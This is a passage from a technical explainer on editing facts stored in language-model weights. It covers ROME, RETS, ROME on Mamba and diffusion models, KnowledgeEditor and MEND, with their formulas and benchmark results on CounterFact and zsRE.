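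Nobody can list all the keys a layer received in training, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from 100,000 keys sampled by running the model on Wikipedia articles. They take keys from every token in those articles, not just from the names of subjects. An average over the sample works as well as a sum, because a constant factor in $C$ cancels out of the formula. They compute $C$ once and reuse it for every edit to that layer.

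### Finding the key and the value

The key should represent the subject in any context, but the hidden state at "Needle" also depends on the words before it. Meng and colleagues therefore let the model generate short random passages $x_j$, place the subject $s$ after each of them, and average the keys at the subject's last token:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s).$$

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" describes using fifty passages of 2 to 10 tokens in its main text, but its implementation notes give twenty, of 5 or 10 tokens each. Averaging over the passages helps modestly. On CounterFact, ROME scored 89.2 with the twenty passages and 86.1 with none, and longer or additional passages made almost no difference. The score is the harmonic mean of reliability, success on rewordings and accuracy on neighbouring subjects. These results are for GPT-2 XL, in which ROME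 edits layer 18 because it is at the centre of the feed-forward effects that causal tracing found.

There is no formula for the value, so they search for it by gradient descent. The model's weights stay frozen during this search. A trial vector $z$ replaces the layer's output at the last subject token, and the search adjusts $z$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\big\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big).$$

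$P_z$ gives the model's probabilities with $z$ in place, and $P$ gives the original ones. The first term rewards a high probability for the new object $o^*$ after the edit prompt $p$, again with random passages before the prompt. In the second term, $p'$ is the subject followed by "is a", and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. The search runs for at most 20 steps, and its result becomes $v_*$.

The KL term matters because $z$ replaces the layer's whole output at that token, including information unrelated to the edited fact. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should still describe it as a tower. Meng and colleagues call the loss of such information "essence drift", and the KL term doesn't always prevent it. After they edited GPT-2 XL to attribute the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft, the model described the game in one continuation as a standard for Microsoft Office.

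### How ROME compared with earlier methods

On zsRE, several methods did about equally well on the edit prompt. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL with 10,000 records, one at a time. The model gave the new answer for 99.8% of them after a ROME edit and for 99.6% after fine-tuning of a single layer. The two editor networks did worse as supplied, with 75.9% for MEND and 65.5% for KnowledgeEditor, but further training on zsRE raised them to 99.4% and 92.4%. Both retrained networks beat ROME on reworded prompts, where MEND reached 99.3%. In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) later measured 87.8% for ROME on reworded prompts with the same model.

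The differences between the methods were much clearer on CounterFact because it tests neighbouring subjects. The table gives results for 7,500 records on GPT-2 XL. Each test compares only the probabilities of the new and the old object.

| Method | Edit prompt | Rewordings | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
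| KnowledgeEditor | 84.3% | 75.4% | 30.9% |
| KnowledgeEditor, trained on CounterFact | 99.9% | 95.8% | 6.9% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 100.0% | 97.0% | 5.5% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method that did well on both reworded prompts and neighbouring subjects. Training the editor networks on CounterFact helped them with rewordings, but they then gave the new object to almost every neighbouring subject. Changing Dai and colleagues' knowledge neurons scored only 28.7% on the edit prompt. Results on GPT-J were similar, with ROME scoring 99.1% on rewordings and 78.9% on neighbours, against 53.6% and 53.9% for MEND.

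ROME's edits nearly always passed the test on rewordings, but they were noticeably weaker there than on the edit prompt. On the edit prompt, the new object's probability exceeded the old one's by 97.9 percentage points on average, compared with 62.7 points on rewordings. Fine-tuning had a margin of 46.6 points on rewordings, and MEND had one of 12.2.

The rival methods' scores are also less certain than ROME's. When Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 10,000 CounterFact records, ROME's results barely changed, but MEND's success rate on edit prompts was 62.3% instead of 99.1%, although Liu and colleagues report using the same settings. The table is best read as a record of how these methods compared in 2022, though ROME's own row is well supported.

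### What the key leaves out

CounterFact has no prompts about other facts concerning the edited subject, and this is where ROME's design is weakest.

GPT-style models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at a token can't depend on later tokens. The key at the end of "Messi" is therefore the same in "Lionel Messi is a native speaker of" and "Lionel Messi plays for the club called", and after an edit the layer returns the same $v_*$ in both. A relation that comes before the subject can influence the key, but ROME averages its key over random passages, which removes most of that influence. Only the KL term protects the subject's other facts, and it is computed on a single prompt.

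After Liu and colleagues used ROME to make Messi a native speaker of Chinese in GPT-2 XL, the model named Shanghai Shenhua as his club instead of FC Barcelona. To measure how common such side effects are, they sorted CounterFact's subjects into people, places, organisations and products, and wrote prompts for each group about relations that the data set doesn't cover. An edited model passes a prompt if it still gives the original model's answer a higher probability than the newly inserted object. Unedited models score 100% by definition. With ROME, the pass rate was 41.1% on GPT-2 XL, 48.5% on GPT-J and 53.6% on Llama-2 7B.

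This is a serious weakness that the original tests could not reveal. A user who corrects one fact about a person would not expect the model to rate the new answer as more likely than the correct one for more than half of the person's other facts. The test may overstate the problem for real corrections, because CounterFact inserts false objects, and "Chinese" fits badly with the model's other associations with Messi. But the cause is general, because the key is the same whichever fact a question asks for.

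ROME edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues point out that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. In the second sentence, the subject is "The iconic landmark in Seattle", and the model must answer before it reads "Space Needle". The key from the first edit therefore never arises, so the edited matrix is unlikely to return the new value. The reversed fact needs its own key and value.

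### Editing at the relation instead of the subject

Taking the key from a later token can make it depend on the relation. Liu and colleagues propose RETS, which uses the last token of the relation. In their prompts, this is also the last token before the answer, so its hidden state can depend on both the subject and the relation.

They chose this position using a variant of causal tracing that adds noise to the relation's tokens instead of the subject's. In GPT-2 XL, restoring feed-forward outputs at the last relation token raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.23 percentage points. Restoring them at any other position raised it by 0.06 points or less. They also converted the hidden state at the last relation token into a ranking of words. The share of top-ranked words that fitted the relation (such as languages after "is a native speaker of") rose until about layer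 36 of 48, so they edit layer 36, which is twice as deep as the layer ROME edits.

A plain edit at this position has the opposite fault to ROME's. The key now says a lot about the relation and rather little about the subject, so a new native language for Messi spreads to other people. In GPT-2 XL, only 35.1% of neighbouring subjects kept their correct answer. To limit this, Liu and colleagues collected keys $K_r$ at the same position from 20,000 CounterFact prompts about many subjects, and added them to $C$:

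$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,\big((C + K_r K_r^T)^{-1}k_*\big)^T,$$

with the same replacement of $C$ inside $\Lambda$. This is ROME's update with extra weight on the keys that need protection. In the two-entry example, raising the 4 in $C$ to 9 would cut the unwanted shift from 0.4 to 0.2.

| Model and method | Edit prompt | Rewordings | Neighbouring subjects | Other facts about the subject | Average |
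|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 76.0% | 41.1% | 78.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, RETS | 100.0% | 71.5% | 68.6% | 78.5% | 79.7% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9% | 99.0% | 79.4% | 48.5% | 81.7% |
| GPT-J, RETS | 100.0% | 74.2% | 65.5% | 83.3% | 80.7% |
| Llama-2 7B, ROME | 99.9% | 93.4% | 77.4% | 53.6% | 81.1% |
| Llama-2 7B, RETS | 98.3% | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.1% | 82.1% |

RETS protects the subject's other facts far better than ROME does, but loses about 20 to 25 points on rewordings and some accuracy on neighbours. The average scores give little reason to prefer RETS, since they differ by about one point and ROME's is higher on GPT-J, though Liu and colleagues describe RETS's performance as the most balanced overall. RETS also made GPT-2 XL's free text more repetitive, with a fluency score of 577.4 against 622.6 for ROME. Without the added keys, RETS scored 626.1, so the protection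 for other subjects seems to cause the repetition. Liu and colleagues took those keys from the data set they tested on, so accuracy on neighbours may be lower on other data.

Rewordings cause trouble because the key comes from the end of the prompt, where the hidden state depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Liu and colleagues compared keys at this position by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The average was 0.39 between rewordings of the same question and 0.54 between prompts that ask about the same relation for different subjects. A single key at this position therefore can't easily cover all the rewordings of a question while excluding other subjects.

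### Direct editing in Mamba

ROME's algebra applies to any matrix, so the method doesn't require a transformer. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, tested ROME on Mamba-2.8b, a recurrent language model with 2.8 billion parameters and neither attention nor feed-forward layers. Each Mamba block has one path that carries information forward from earlier tokens and another that computes a gate, which controls how much of that information passes. The block multiplies the two results entry by entry and sends the product through an output matrix $W_o$, which adds to the hidden state much as $W_{proj}$ does in a transformer.

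Sen Sharma and colleagues edited the first 2,000 CounterFact records one layer at a time, trying $W_o$ and the input matrix of each path. All three matrices gave high overall scores over a range of early and middle layers, but $W_o$ worked best. Edits to the gate's matrix failed abruptly at some middle layers, and edits to the other input matrix in early layers generalised poorly to rewordings. With $W_o$, success on rewordings dropped after about layer 43. In tracing, restoring the hidden state at the subject's last token had almost no effect beyond layer 46, which suggests that the model has already passed on the necessary information about the subject by then.

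Tracing in Mamba pointed to the last token of the subject, as it did in transformers. Sen Sharma and colleagues speculate that any architecture that reads from left to right will show this pattern, because a model can recognise a whole name only once it reaches the end.

### Direct editing in masked diffusion models

Masked diffusion models can test that idea because they don't process text from left to right. They start with mask tokens in place of the answer and fill them in over several steps, and each token can draw on the words on both sides of it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* adapts MEMIT, ROME's successor, to edit two of these models, LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion). Edits again worked best at the last subject token, in early to middle layers. Dream started with weights from a left-to-right model, but LLaDA did not, so left-to-right processing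 can't be the whole explanation.

The adaptation is small. For an edit that changes Messi's team to "Inter Miami", the prompt ends with two mask tokens, and the search for $v_*$ raises the probability of "Inter" at the first and "Miami" at the second. The masks must also be in the prompt when the editor computes the key, because in these models later tokens can affect the hidden state at the subject.

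This was enough on CounterFact, where LLaDA produced the new answer for 91% of the edit prompts and Dream for 97%, with 500 edits in one batch. But nearly all of CounterFact's new answers are a single token long (20,442 of 20,877 under LLaDA's tokenizer). A further test used 200 facts per answer length from KAMEL, a set of facts with longer answers, to compare each diffusion model with a left-to-right model of similar size. The table shows the share of edits that produced the complete new answer. The last two rows include a correction to the search for $v_*$.

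| Model | 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B (left to right) | 98% | 95% | 92% | 89% |
| LLaDA | 92% | 60% | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (left to right) | 100% | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| Dream | 97% | 88% | 47% | 34% |
| LLaDA, corrected | – | 87% | 76% | 73% |
| Dream, corrected | – | 99% | 90% | 80% |

The original search optimises $v_*$ only for an answer that consists entirely of masks. Once the model fills in one token, the input differs from the one used to optimise the edit. In LLaDA, some edits initially made every token of the answer the top prediction. In 33% to 53% of these cases, depending on the answer's length, revealing just the first correct token made at least one of the remaining predictions wrong. As a result, many failed answers were partly right, such as "dance" where the edit called for "trance".

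The correction reveals some of the answer's tokens at random at each step of the search, so that $v_*$ also has to work for partly completed answers. It also uses more search steps, four times as many for LLaDA. In a control run with the extra steps but no revealed tokens, success on four-token answers rose from 27% to 39%, compared with 73% for the full correction, so most of the gain comes from the revealed tokens. Rewordings remain difficult, although the correction raised success on them for four-token answers from 14% to 36% in LLaDA and from 20% to 60% in Dream.

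## How does an auxiliary network turn a gradient into an edit?

An editor network learns to make edits from thousands of examples, whereas ROME calculates each edit with a formula. A typical example contains a question with its new answer, a rewording of that question, and an unrelated question whose answer should stay the same. During training, the editor network outputs a change to the language model's weights. Gradient descent adjusts the editor network, but not the language model, so that later changes produce better answers to these questions. After training, the editor network can edit a new fact from a single question and answer.

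The examples provide information about how far the change should spread, which fine-tuning on one sentence lacks. KnowledgeEditor and MEND both start from the fine-tuning gradient and learn to modify it so that the edit changes fewer other answers.

### KnowledgeEditor

De Cao and colleagues give KnowledgeEditor the question, the model's old answer and the new answer, for example "What is the capital of Namibia?", "Namibia" and "Windhoek". An LSTM, which is a network that processes text one token after another, reads all three in both directions. A further network condenses the result into one vector, from which five small networks compute a number $\eta$ and four vectors $p$, $q$, $r$ and $t$ for each weight matrix $W$. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss on the new answer with respect to $W$, the edit is

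$$\Delta W = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\eta)\,\big(S \odot G + B\big), \qquad S = p\,\mathrm{softmax}(q)^T, \qquad B = r\,\mathrm{softmax}(t)^T.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The sigmoid gives a number between 0 and 1 that acts as a gate. When this number is near 0, the matrix barely changes. $S$ scales the gradient, and $B$ is an offset added to it. The softmax turns a vector into positive numbers that sum to 1.

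$S$ and $B$ are outer products because a network that produced all their entries separately would be far too large. A 768 by 768 matrix, the size of an attention matrix in BERT-base, has 589,824 entries, but two vectors of length 768 can specify an outer product of that size. However, the editor can't scale every weight independently, because multiplying $G$ by $S$ entry by entry multiplies each row of $G$ by one number and each column by another. Even with outer products, KnowledgeEditor has 54 million parameters for BERT-base and 67 million for BART-base, about half as many as the models it edits.

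De Cao and colleagues found that their editor needed the gradient to work well. A version that computed the weight change from the text alone took about ten times as long to reach the same accuracy on fact-checking, and it never worked acceptably on question answering.

### Training with a limit on side effects

KnowledgeEditor learns by solving a constrained problem. Let $\phi$ be the editor's weights, $\theta$ the language model's original weights and $\theta'$ its weights after the edit. For a question $x$ with new answer $a$, the objective is

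$$\min_\phi \sum_{\hat{x} \in P^x} L(\theta'; \hat{x}, a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_{KL}(\theta, \theta') \le \varepsilon.$$

$P^x$ contains the question and, optionally, rewordings of it. $C_{KL}$ is the KL divergence between the original and the edited model, summed over other inputs, and the margin $\varepsilon$ is the largest divergence allowed. The editor should therefore make the new answer as probable as possible without changing the model's predictions on other inputs by more than this margin.

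Gradient descent can't enforce such a limit directly, so De Cao and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ and solve

$$\min_\phi \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \sum_{\hat{x} \in P^x} L(\theta'; \hat{x}, a) + \lambda\,\big(C_{KL}(\theta, \theta') - \varepsilon\big).$$

$\lambda$ grows while the divergence is above the margin, which increases the penalty on the editor for side effects, and shrinks once the divergence falls below the margin. Checking every other input at each step would take too long, so the divergence is estimated from a sample of them.

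The margin should end up small, but an editor trained with a very small margin from the start may never learn to make successful edits. De Cao and colleagues therefore start with a looser margin and multiply it by 0.8 when the editor successfully changes more than 90% of predictions on validation data. For fact-checking, this lowers the margin from 0.1 to 0.001.

### What KnowledgeEditor achieved

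De Cao and colleagues tested the method on two models. One was a BERT-base model that judges whether claims from FEVER, a fact-checking data set, are true or false. Each edit reverses its verdict on one claim. The other was a BART-base model that answers zsRE questions. Each edit changes its answer to one that it had ranked below its first choice. The researchers made the rewordings by translating the text into German and back. "Others kept" is the share of other inputs on which the edited model still agrees with the original.

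| Method | BERT: edit prompt | BERT: rewordings | BERT: others kept | BART: edit prompt | BART: rewordings | BART: others kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100.0% | 95.58% | 86.95% | 100.0% | 97.77% | 67.55% |
| Fine-tuning, first layer | 100.0% | 42.24% | 99.44% | 98.68% | 89.86% | 91.43% |
| Constrained fine-tuning, all layers | 100.0% | 83.30% | 94.07% | 80.65% | 76.41% | 95.56% |
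| KnowledgeEditor | 98.80% | 82.69% | 98.14% | 94.65% | 86.50% | 98.73% |
| KnowledgeEditor, trained with rewordings | 98.50% | 95.25% | 98.55% | 94.12% | 91.20% | 98.56% |
| KnowledgeEditor, limit on weights instead of outputs | 99.10% | 99.01% | 45.10% | 99.10% | 97.16% | 46.66% |

KnowledgeEditor was the only method that did well on all three measures for both models. Fine-tuning every layer of BART changed about a third of the other answers, while KnowledgeEditor changed fewer than 2%. Its success rate on BART's edit prompts is lower partly because it makes only one attempt. When De Cao and colleagues repeated the edit until the answer changed, success rose from 94.65% to 99.23%, and the model still kept 97.79% of its other answers.

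Training on rewordings raised success on rewordings by 12.6 percentage points for BERT and 4.7 points for BART, and had almost no effect on the other two measures. De Cao and colleagues describe these as improvements of over 70% and over 30%, which is correct only as a reduction in errors. At test time the editor receives only the original question, so the improvement must come from what it learned about rewordings in general. But the test rewordings came from the same translation procedure as the training ones, which probably made them easier. On rewordings written by people, which exist for some zsRE questions, the gain for BART was smaller, from 92.06% to 94.53%.

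The last row of the table confirms De Cao and colleagues' objection to limiting the size of the weight change. When this limit replaced the KL limit, the editor changed nearly every answer it was meant to change, but also more than half of the answers that should have stayed the same. *EMSEdit* (2025) still trains an editor network with a penalty on the squared size of the weight change, because computing a loss on unrelated inputs slows training. The two systems differ in other ways, but KnowledgeEditor's result is a reason to test the locality of such an editor carefully.

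KnowledgeEditor could change attention matrices as well as feed-forward layers. In BART, it mainly changed the attention matrices that determine how strongly one token draws on another, which surprised De Cao and colleagues. This result fits the evidence that attention is involved in recalling facts but, as with ROME, a successful edit doesn't show where the fact was stored.

### Why the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of outer products

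MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition) gives the editor network the gradient itself as input. The gradient of a $d \times d$ matrix has $d^2$ entries, or 100 million if $d$ is 10,000. Mitchell and colleagues make this input practical by using the gradient's simple structure.

Let $u$ be the vector that enters a matrix $W$ when the model processes one token, and let $z = Wu$ be the vector that comes out. Let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output, so that $\delta_i = \partial L / \partial z_i$. Since $z_i = \sum_j W_{ij}u_j$, the weight $W_{ij}$ affects only the output $z_i$, and it does so in proportion to $u_j$. By the chain rule,

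$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i\,u_j, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \nabla_W L = \delta u^T.$$

For example, if $u = (1, 2)$ and $\delta = (3, -1)$, then

$$\nabla_W L = \begin{pmatrix}3\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3 & 6\\ -1 & -2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both rows are multiples of $u$, so the matrix has rank one, and we can store $u$ and $\delta$ instead without losing information. In two dimensions both versions have four numbers, but for $d = 10{,}000$ this replaces 100 million numbers with 20,000.

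The model applies the same matrix to every token, so the full gradient adds up one outer product per token:

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_t \delta_t u_t^T.$$

If a second token in the example had $u = (0, 1)$ and $\delta = (1, 1)$, the sum of the two outer products would be $\begin{pmatrix}3 & 7\\ -1 & -1\end{pmatrix}$, which has rank two. MEND processes each token's pair of vectors separately and then sums the resulting outer products, so the final edit can have a rank as high as the number of tokens.

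### How changing the two vectors improves an edit

The same example shows why an editor might change $u$ and $\delta$. A gradient step with step size 0.1 replaces $W$ with $W - 0.1\,\delta u^T$. For any input $u'$, the output then moves by

$$-0.1\,(u \cdot u')\,\delta.$$

For the original input $(1, 2)$, the product $u \cdot u'$ is 5, so the output moves by $(-1.5,\ 0.5)$. An input of $(1, 1)$ from an unrelated question would have a product of 3 with $u$, so its output would move by $(-0.9,\ 0.3)$, more than half as far. The edit changes the output for every input whose product with $u$ is not zero.

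Suppose an editor replaces $u$ with $\tilde{u} = (-5, 5)$. The product with $(1, 2)$ is still 5, so the edit has the same effect on the original input. The product with $(1, 1)$ is 0, so the unrelated output doesn't change. An editor can therefore change $u$ to control which inputs the edit affects, and $\delta$ to control the direction in which their outputs move.

ROME similarly replaces $k_*$ with $C^{-1}k_*$. It calculates the replacement from the keys that a layer receives in ordinary text, whereas MEND learns its replacements from sample edits.

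### How many parameters this saves

Without the decomposition, even a linear editor would be enormous. Mapping all $d^2$ entries of the gradient to the two vectors of a rank-one edit takes one weight per input-output pair, which is $d^2 \times 2d = 2d^3$ weights. With $d = 10{,}000$, that is two trillion weights, far more than the language model has.

MEND takes only the $2d$ numbers in $u$ and $\delta$ as input and returns $2d$ numbers. A full matrix between them would still have $4d^2$ weights, or 400 million. MEND therefore writes each of its matrices as a product $UV$, where $V$ maps the $2d$ numbers to a shorter vector of length $r$ and $U$ maps that vector back to $2d$ numbers. Together, $U$ and $V$ have only $4dr$ weights, so for a fixed $r$ the editor's size grows linearly with $d$.

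### Inside MEND's editor network

For each token and each matrix it edits, MEND turns $u$ and $\delta$ into a contribution to the edit in four steps.

1. It normalises every entry of $u$ and $\delta$ to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the tokens in the training edits, because the raw values can differ by several orders of magnitude. It joins the two normalised vectors into one vector $e$.
2. A first block adds a correction to $e$:

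$$q = e + \sigma\big(s_1 \odot (U_1V_1e + b) + o_1\big).$$

3. A second block adds a correction to $q$:

$$\tilde{e} = q + \sigma\big(s_2 \odot U_2V_2q + o_2\big).$$

4. It splits $\tilde{e}$ into a new input vector $\tilde{u}$ and a new output gradient $\tilde{\delta}$.

Here $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The edited matrix is

$$\tilde{W} = W - \alpha \sum_t \tilde{\delta}_t \tilde{u}_t^T,$$

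where $\alpha$ is a step size that MEND learns for each layer.

$U_1$ and $U_2$ are all zeros at the start of training, so both corrections are zero and the network returns its input unchanged. The first edits are therefore close to ordinary gradient steps, apart from the effect of normalisation, and training improves on them. A network with random starting weights would distort the gradient and then have to learn how to use it.

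In MEND, matrices of the same shape share an editor network, so all the feed-forward layers of a model need only two networks, one for $W_{fc}$ and one for $W_{proj}$. The scales $s_1$ and $s_2$ and the offsets $o_1$ and $o_2$ differ between layers, which lets the shared network treat each layer somewhat differently. In their main experiments, Mitchell and colleagues edited the feed-forward layers in the last three blocks of GPT-style models, and in the last two blocks of both the encoder and the decoder of BART and T5.

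Recent editor networks still use this design. *HiEdit* (2026), an editor for long sequences of edits, decomposes the gradient and shares weights between layers in the same way. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) adapts MEND to models that process images as well as text. Some of these models, such as Gemma-3, have gated feed-forward layers with a third matrix, and the adapted editor changes only the other two.

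### Training MEND

MEND learns from examples like this one, which Mitchell and colleagues take from zsRE:

- *Edit:* "Which continent is Mount Andrews on?" with the new answer "South America".
- *Rewording:* "In which continent is Mount Andrews located?" with the same new answer.
- *Unrelated question:* "To which fictional work does Dennis Rickman belong in?", whose answer (*EastEnders*) should stay the same.

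In *Editing the Behaviors of Large Pre-trained Neural Networks* (Mitchell, 2022), a lecture on the method, training consists of an inner loop that makes an edit and an outer loop that checks it. In the inner loop, the language model processes the edit question, backpropagation supplies $u$ and $\delta$ for each token, and MEND computes the edited weights. The outer loop runs the edited model on the other two questions and computes two losses. If $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities before and after the edit, $x'$ is the rewording, $y'$ is its new answer and $x_{loc}$ is the unrelated question, the losses are

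$$L_e = -\log p'(y' \mid x'), \qquad L_{loc} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x_{loc})\,\big\|\,p'(\cdot \mid x_{loc})\big).$$

The first is high if the edit doesn't reach the rewording, and the second is high if it changes the unrelated answer. MEND minimises the total

$$L = c\,L_e + L_{loc}, \qquad c = 0.1,$$

by adjusting only the editor's weights. The edit itself goes into a temporary copy of the selected matrices, so the next example starts again from the original language model.

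KnowledgeEditor sets a limit on side effects and tightens it over time, whereas MEND gives them a fixed weight relative to the edit loss $L_e$. With $c = 0.1$, which Mitchell and colleagues used for every model, a given increase in $L_{loc}$ adds as much to the total loss as an increase ten times as large in $L_e$.

Calculating the KL divergence over every possible text answer would take too much computation. For zsRE, Mitchell and colleagues calculate it only at the tokens of the recorded answer, such as "EastEnders", so the loss doesn't directly cover changes to other possible answers. They trained each editor on a single graphics processor in less than a day, even for models with more than 10 billion parameters, but each language model needs its own editor. They suggest that one editor might learn to edit several models, but they didn't try this.

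### How well MEND worked in 2021

The table shows the edit success that Mitchell and colleagues reported for the four largest models they tested, averaged over the edit prompt and its variants. The GPT models had to continue a Wikipedia passage with ten prescribed tokens, and the T5 models had to give new answers to zsRE questions.

| Method | GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) | GPT-J (6 billion) | T5-XL (2.8 billion) | T5-XXL (11 billion) |
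|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning with KL penalty | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| MEND | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

On GPT-J, MEND also raised perplexity on unrelated text less than fine-tuning did, by 0.031 compared with 0.125. On T5-XXL, where fine-tuning already worked well, MEND offered little improvement.

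The GPT figures are weak evidence about editing facts, because another language model wrote the ten-token continuations. Mitchell and colleagues made the variants of each prompt by cutting up to half of the passage from its beginning. A success of 0.88 on GPT-J therefore means the model usually reproduced a prescribed phrase even when part of the preceding text was missing. On the later CounterFact tests, MEND's edits to GPT-J worked on far fewer rewordings. All of Mitchell and colleagues' scores may also be slightly too high, because they come from validation data that was partly used to decide when to stop training.

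KnowledgeEditor's failure is surprising because it had a success of 0.98 on zsRE with BART-base in the same set of experiments. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that it is hard to turn the text of an edit directly into instructions for changing weights. They also point out that KnowledgeEditor's scale and offset matrices have rank one however long the new answer is. The edit as a whole can have a higher rank, because the scaled gradient still contains a term for every token, but KnowledgeEditor scales each row and column by the same factor in all of those terms. MEND can change the vectors for each token differently.

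No one has tested either explanation directly, and model size can't be the only cause. KnowledgeEditor scored only 0.25 for success on continuing Wikipedia passages with distilGPT-2, which has 82 million parameters. But it worked well on zsRE edit prompts with the much larger GPT-2 XL after Meng and colleagues trained it further. The near-zero scores probably reflect the harder task and the training setup as well as model size.

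MEND's edits also worked better in feed-forward layers than in attention layers. When Mitchell and colleagues changed only attention matrices in the same blocks, success fell from 0.88 to 0.54 on GPT-J and from 0.89 to 0.78 on T5-XXL. They note that feed-forward layers hold most of a model's parameters, which may fully explain the difference. KnowledgeEditor's tendency to edit attention matrices in BART therefore does not generalize to all editor networks.

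### Which parts of MEND matter

Mitchell and colleagues removed or simplified one component at a time in two small models.

| Version of MEND | Wikipedia passages, distilGPT-2: edit success | Wikipedia passages, distilGPT-2: perplexity increase | zsRE, BART-base: edit success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.86 | 0.225 | >0.99 |
| Separate editor for each matrix | 0.86 | 0.195 | >0.99 |
| No input normalisation | 0.02 | 0.370 | 0.97 |
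| Random start | 0.27 | 0.898 | 0.94 |
| Changes only $u$ | 0.63 | 0.559 | 0.98 |
| Changes only $\delta$ | 0.80 | 0.445 | 0.99 |
| Changes only the shorter of the two | 0.80 | 0.593 | 0.98 |

Without normalisation, success on Wikipedia passages fell from 0.86 to 0.02. Starting from random weights was nearly as harmful, and either change made training take about ten times as long. Sharing one editor between layers barely hurt performance. On zsRE every version scored at least 0.94, which suggests the task was too easy to distinguish good editors from poor ones.

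Versions of MEND that change only one vector are smaller. Mitchell and colleagues argue that changing only the shorter vector could make MEND practical for models with more than 100 billion parameters. But that version more than doubled the damage to unrelated text, and they didn't test it on large models.

### Several edits at once

MEND makes several edits at once by computing each one separately from the original model and adding them together. Mitchell and colleagues compared this with Sinitsin and colleagues' method, which prepares the model in advance. They tested both methods on BART-base with zsRE questions, and trained each for the number of simultaneous edits in the test.

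| Simultaneous edits | MEND: edit success | MEND: loss of accuracy on other questions | Prepared model: edit success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.002 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.005 | 0.94 |
| 25 | 0.89 | 0.011 | 0.35 |
| 75 | 0.78 | 0.011 | 0.16 |
| 125 | 0.67 | 0.012 | 0.11 |

MEND did far better than the prepared model, but a third of its edits failed when it made 125 at once. The loss of accuracy on other questions stayed near one percentage point, so the main problem at this scale was failed edits. The edits probably interfered with each other. Each edit shifts the output for every input that overlaps with its $\tilde{u}$, so one edit can partly undo another, and simply adding the edits together doesn't correct for this. Editors for thousands of facts need a better way of combining edits.

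### An editor learns the boundaries that its examples show

MEND can sometimes distinguish very similar questions. Mitchell and colleagues edited T5-small to answer "Who is India's PM?" with Narendra Modi, and then to name Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK. The edited model gave Johnson for "Who is the UK PM?" and still gave Modi for "Who is the prime minister of India?"

The same model failed on an edit to Mexico's president, after which it also named the new president as vice president. The training examples help explain this. They pair each edit with an unrelated question chosen at random, such as an edit about Mount Andrews with a question about a character in *EastEnders*. They almost never pair a question about a president with one about the vice president of the same country. An editor that changes both of those answers therefore still does well on both training losses, because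 the reworded version of the edited question gets the new answer and the unrelated question keeps its old one.

Mitchell and colleagues found similar errors in T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters. After they corrected the maker of the Astra to Opel, the model still attributed the Mustang to Ford and the Wrangler to Jeep, but it now attributed the F-150 and the Golf to Opel. An edit can also fail to apply to other wordings of the same question. After they corrected the designer of the Burj Khalifa, the model gave the new answer to "What firm was behind the design for the Burj Khalifa?" but not to the oddly worded "What firm did the Burj Khalifa?" Mitchell and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how often such errors occur.

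The obvious remedy is to train on harder examples, and *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022) introduces a dataset that includes them. In one example, an edit changes the class of the ship USS Lawrence. The edited model must then reject the old class in a true-or-false question, but keep its answer about the class of USS Sumner. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues selected near misses like the USS Sumner question automatically, by choosing questions with similar meanings.

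They doubt, however, that better examples are enough. They think the gradient is a poor guide to how far an edit should spread, because different parts of a network may handle different questions on the same subject. The gradient for one question may then reveal little about which weights matter for another. Their alternative, SERAC, leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores each edit as text. A separate classifier decides whether a new question falls within the scope of a stored edit. If it does, a small second model uses that edit to answer the question.

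Changing the training examples does make a difference. KnowledgeEditor reached more rewordings after training on them, and *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) made edits reach more consequences of a fact by training a MEND-style editor on questions about those consequences. Using more demanding facts is not enough, since MEND spread new answers to almost every neighbouring subject after training on CounterFact.

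## How are thousands of facts edited in one batch?

MEMIT and MALMEN, two methods built for large batches, use least squares to find a single weight change that fits all the facts together. MEND instead computes each edit separately and adds the results, and a third of its edits failed when Mitchell and colleagues combined 125 of them.

### Why adding up separate edits fails

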